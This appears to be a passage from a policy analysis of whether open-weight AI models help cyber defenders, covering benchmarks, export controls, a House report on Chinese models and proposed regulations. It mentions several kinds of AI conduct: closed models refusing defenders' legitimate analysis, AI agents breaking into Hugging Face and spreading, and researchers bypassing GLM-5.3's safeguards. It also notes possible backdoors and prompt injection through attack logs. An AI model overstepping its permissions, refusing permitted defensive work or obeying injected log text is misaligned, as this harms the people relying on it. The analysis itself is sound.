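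A larger alliance also tells more people about flaws that have no public fix. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a given flaw during the embargo, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 17 percent with 19 members (1 − 0.99¹⁹) and 78 percent with 150. An alliance can limit this risk by telling only the members it needs for a particular fix, which is Red Hat's usual rule for embargoes, but then most members get less for their contribution.

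#### Legal worries

Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the industry needs agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its task. It is also unclear who should pay if a response team patches an abandoned library and the patch breaks a hospital's software, since open-source licences usually exclude liability.

Members that compete with one another also have to consider antitrust law. Sharing a flaw and its fix is unlikely to cause trouble. Competitors who agreed to withhold fixes from a rival, or to stop buying from a supplier named in an incident report, would face much greater legal risk. Neutral control of the kind the SAFE draft recommends would reduce that risk, as would publishing the rules on who receives a fix and when.

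#### Fixes that nobody installs

None of these bodies can make a company install an update. Anthropic's count of 629 covers fixes that projects have released, and the company warns that a release does not guarantee wide installation. To learn how much safer its work has made people, an alliance could follow one serious flaw for several months and publish the share of downloads that still contain it. Registries such as PyPI already count downloads, but those counts would miss machines that installed the old version years ago and have not been updated since.

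## The case for defending with open models

In the launch text of the Open Secure AI Alliance, Nvidia bases its case for open models mainly on the investigation at Hugging Face, where closed models refused to analyse the attack and an open-weight model did the work. The argument has five steps:

1. Closed models can refuse to help defenders in an emergency.
2. Open-weight models are good enough to do the work instead.
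3. Attackers will get strong AI anyway, so publishing weights adds little to their power.
4. Software becomes safer when more people can inspect it.
5. Governments should therefore not restrict open models broadly.

Nvidia does not want open models to replace closed ones. It also admits that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards.

### The letter of July 2026

Many of the same companies had made this case three days earlier in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it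 to the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter, although they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not sign it. The letter asks policymakers for much the same thing as the alliance does, so the alliance's political message probably isn't why Google and OpenAI didn't join.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls. These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false.

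The agents had already broken into Hugging Face and spread when the investigators turned to GLM 5.2, so the model helped to explain the attack rather than stop it. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) incorrectly describes Hugging Face as facing "an imminent cyberattack" that it could deal with only because it had open models.

### When a closed model refuses

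OpenAI and Anthropic can answer that they now give approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. The strength of that answer depends on who qualifies and how fast. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. A bank with a large security team can register in advance, but a small hospital may apply only on the day it finds an intruder, when it can't wait. Hugging Face got such access from OpenAI only after the break-in.

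A customer can also lose access through no fault of its own. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). A company whose emergency plan relied on either model would have had to switch to a different one.

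Even with instant approval, the investigators would still have to send their log, including stolen passwords, to another company. Running an open model on their own machines would avoid this, but a large model needs expensive hardware. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the family that followed GLM 5.2, has 320 billion weights, which take up 160 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. A company without suitable machines would have to rent them, so the log would still leave its systems.

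Both closed and open models can fail a defender who hasn't prepared. A careful company would register for access to a closed model and also choose and test an open one before it needs either.

### How good the open models are

The UK AI Security Institute compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short security tasks, the open model GLM 5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated company network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into, GLM 5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months for most of 2025.

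At list prices, GLM 5.2 also cost less than Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models always solved ($6.12 per task, compared with $15.17).

AISI tested attack skills, which defenders also need to test their own systems. Other studies cover tasks closer to everyday defence. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 19 open and seven closed models on writing rules for detecting attacks. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models on finding unknown flaws in the core of Windows without its source code.

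Two further comparisons concern exploits. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a joint test by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 41 flaws in V8, a browser engine. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. It also cites a test on repairing known flaws.

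| Task | Open-weight models | Closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing detection rules | The best matched the best closed models | | *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* |
| Repairing known flaws | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 80% | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: 81–84% | Lbath and colleagues |
| Finding unknown flaws in Windows | 13–19 each | 25–116 each | *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* |
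| Gaining full code execution through 41 browser flaws | Kimi K3: none | The best: about 20 | *Sovereign by necessity?* |
| Building complete exploits in 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% | Lbath and colleagues |

Open models did about as well as closed ones at writing detection rules and fixing known flaws, but much worse at finding new flaws in Windows. A defender who can't afford a closed model may still do better with an open one than with nothing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest cost per flaw of all seven models in the Windows test.

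The tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 counted exploit success differently, so the two results do not show a sudden leap from one model to the other. GLM-5.3's score does show that an open model can quickly catch up with a particular closed one. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. Anthropic had newer models by then, so matching Mythos Preview did not put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models.

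The software around a model also affects the result. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* cites a test in which AI systems looked for one common type of website flaw. GLM 5.2 scored 39 percent, slightly ahead of two set-ups that used Anthropic's Claude Code, but the testing company's own purpose-built system scored 53 to 61 percent. A security team may therefore gain more from better tools than from a better model.

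None of these tests covers the job GLM 5.2 did at Hugging Face, which was to read a long record of an attack. Such a record contains text the attacker wrote, which could include instructions meant to mislead the model. CAISI tried publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM 5.2, and none succeeded. GLM 5.2 also resisted CAISI's own testers for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as American closed models. These results are reassuring, but they do not measure how accurately the model reads a log.

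### What published weights add to an attacker's power

Attackers can get strong AI without open weights. The group that Anthropic reported in November 2025 used Claude, a closed model. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting the best models delays the spread of their abilities by only months.

Publishing weights may still add significant risk. Anthropic could read the group's instructions and see what it was doing when it misused Claude, but no developer can watch someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine. AISI points out that the developer can also never withdraw the published model or improve its safeguards. Users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

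Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Baptista and Chen quote an AI governance researcher who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai also added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It can run these on its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

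*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, so an outside check is useful. AISI, which has no model to sell, found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither organisation's tests show how many criminals use these models.

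There is some evidence that attackers use open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM 5.2's limits. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool with a DeepSeek model. It is not clear whether the attacker would have failed without them.

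However, *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lbath and colleagues likewise found no evidence that attackers were generally quicker to start using a flaw after its disclosure. These findings make an immediate wave of attacks unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller effect, because victims usually can't tell which model an intruder used.

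#### What a few months are worth

Delaying criminals' access to a powerful model by a few months could still help defenders. In the earlier example of slow patching, the number of unpatched machines halves every 30 days. If criminals get the model 120 days after defenders do, only one machine in 16 is still open to a flaw whose fix came out when defenders got the model. The delay helps much less with flaws that no one has fixed, and projects had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

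*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when withholding model weights does good, similarly distinguishes having a capable model from being protected. Withholding weights loses some of its benefit if it also keeps the model from maintainers who would have used it for repairs.

### More people inspecting, and too few repairing

The letter's signatories compare open models with open-source software, which many people can examine and improve. But weights are harder to examine than source code. A programmer can see in the source that a loader doesn't check a file name, while nobody can find a hidden trigger in Kimi K3 by reading its 2.8 trillion weights.

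Anthropic disputes that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights. Both can be right, because access makes this research possible but does not guarantee that it will produce a safeguard. A safeguard is also of limited use if people can remove it from their copies.

Nvidia also expects open models to help more people find flaws in ordinary software. There is good evidence that more people are finding them, but not that open models are the cause. Lbath and colleagues found 10,326 different finders credited in vulnerability records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70 percent of the credits. Where the age of the code was known, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

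Some of those old flaws were in the Linux kernel and had gone unnoticed even though anyone could read its source. They were probably found in 2026 because of new tools, which included closed models.

Finding a flaw helps users only if someone repairs it. Lbath and colleagues compared how often this happened in programmes that deliver their reports in different ways:

| How the reports arrive | Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
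|---|---|---|---|
| Through the project's own workflow | Google's OSS-Fuzz, 2021 | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| As a small, selected set | Google's Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| In bulk | Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 24% |
| In bulk, after an outside review | Anthropic | 1,871 | 25% |
| In bulk, without that review | Anthropic | 3,216 | 5% |

The programmes looked at different software and found flaws of different severity, so the method of delivery cannot explain the whole difference. The newer programmes have also had less time for fixes to arrive. Still, the figures support Lbath and colleagues' advice that maintainers should run AI tools on their own code, since the person who sees a flaw can then also repair it.

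Open models suit this advice because they are cheap and let a maintainer keep unpublished findings private. But a maintainer can do the same work with a closed model, and Anthropic already offers free scans. The argument for more inspectors therefore supports giving maintainers good tools and time, whether or not the models have open weights.

### A Chinese model in an American argument

In the alliance's main example, GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was used to clean up after a break-in by agents from the American company OpenAI. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* pointed out that neither company had joined the alliance.

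On November 20, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report criticising American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announced the results of the investigation, which began in April. The investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). DoorDash had also signed the July letter and joined the alliance.

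The chairs compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment. The chairs warn that models are harder to trace than hardware because people can adapt and rename them. They also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and argue that China's government wants other countries to depend on its technology.

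The comparison with Huawei fits a company that builds a product around a Chinese model, since switching may be expensive. It fits less well for an investigator who uses one for a few days and can delete it afterwards. If the weights are in a data-only format and a sound loader opens them on a machine without an internet connection, the model also can't send the log to China.

The chairs' warning that ordinary tests may miss hidden behaviour is stronger. A backdoor in GLM 5.2 could have hidden parts of the attack from Hugging Face's investigators, though the public evidence does not suggest it did. An investigator could reduce the risk by giving the same log to models from two unrelated developers and comparing the answers, which would be a sensible precaution with an American model too.

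The accusation of copying is relevant to whether buyers should reward any companies that copied, but even if true, it doesn't affect how well GLM 5.2 reads a log.

The chairs find that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance. Their first group of recommendations is about building one, so they do not oppose open models in general. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a milder bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

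### Which rules the argument counts against

To make its case against a broad ban, the alliance has to show that closed models sometimes don't meet defenders' needs, that open models can do the defensive work, and that a ban would hurt defenders more than it would hurt attackers. It doesn't have to show that more inspectors make software safer, though that would be a further benefit.

The argument against banning American companies from using open models is strong, and Anthropic agrees with its conclusion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in the company's statement that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban on publishing weights is harder to argue against, because it could keep a model from attackers as well as defenders. But American law would not necessarily stop a Chinese company from publishing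 a model abroad.

The argument is weaker against narrower rules. The table applies several such rules to Hugging Face in July 2026, when GLM 5.2 had been available for about a month.

| Rule | Could Hugging Face have used GLM 5.2? | Does the argument count against the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| No capable open models in American companies | No | Yes |
| No Chinese models in American companies | No | Yes, unless there is an equally good open model from elsewhere |
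| No Chinese models in federal contract work or sensitive infrastructure | Probably, unless the rule covered model hubs | Only for defenders in those fields |
| Two weeks of early access for vetted defenders before release | Yes | Hardly |
| Safety tests before release, with no power to block it | Yes | No |
| Safety tests before release, with power to block it | Only if it passed | It depends on what the tests find |

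Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It also wants tighter controls on selling chips to China and action against large-scale copying of models. Amodei doubts the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example, however, comes from biology, where someone might make a virus much faster than others could produce and distribute a vaccine. Software developers, by contrast, can sometimes send out a fix within hours. Lbath and colleagues cite Anthropic itself as expecting defenders to gain the advantage in computer security over time.

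Mandatory tests could also help Anthropic commercially if they delayed its open competitors. But the proposal would also apply to Anthropic's own models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Nvidia also calls for "rigorous evaluation" of open models, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether a government should be able to stop a release.

The United States had not settled that question by late 2026. Tech Policy Press reports that the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation. Z.ai voluntarily held back weights for two weeks for safety tests, so at least one Chinese developer is willing to do so, but this is not evidence that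 it would cancel a release if the results were bad.
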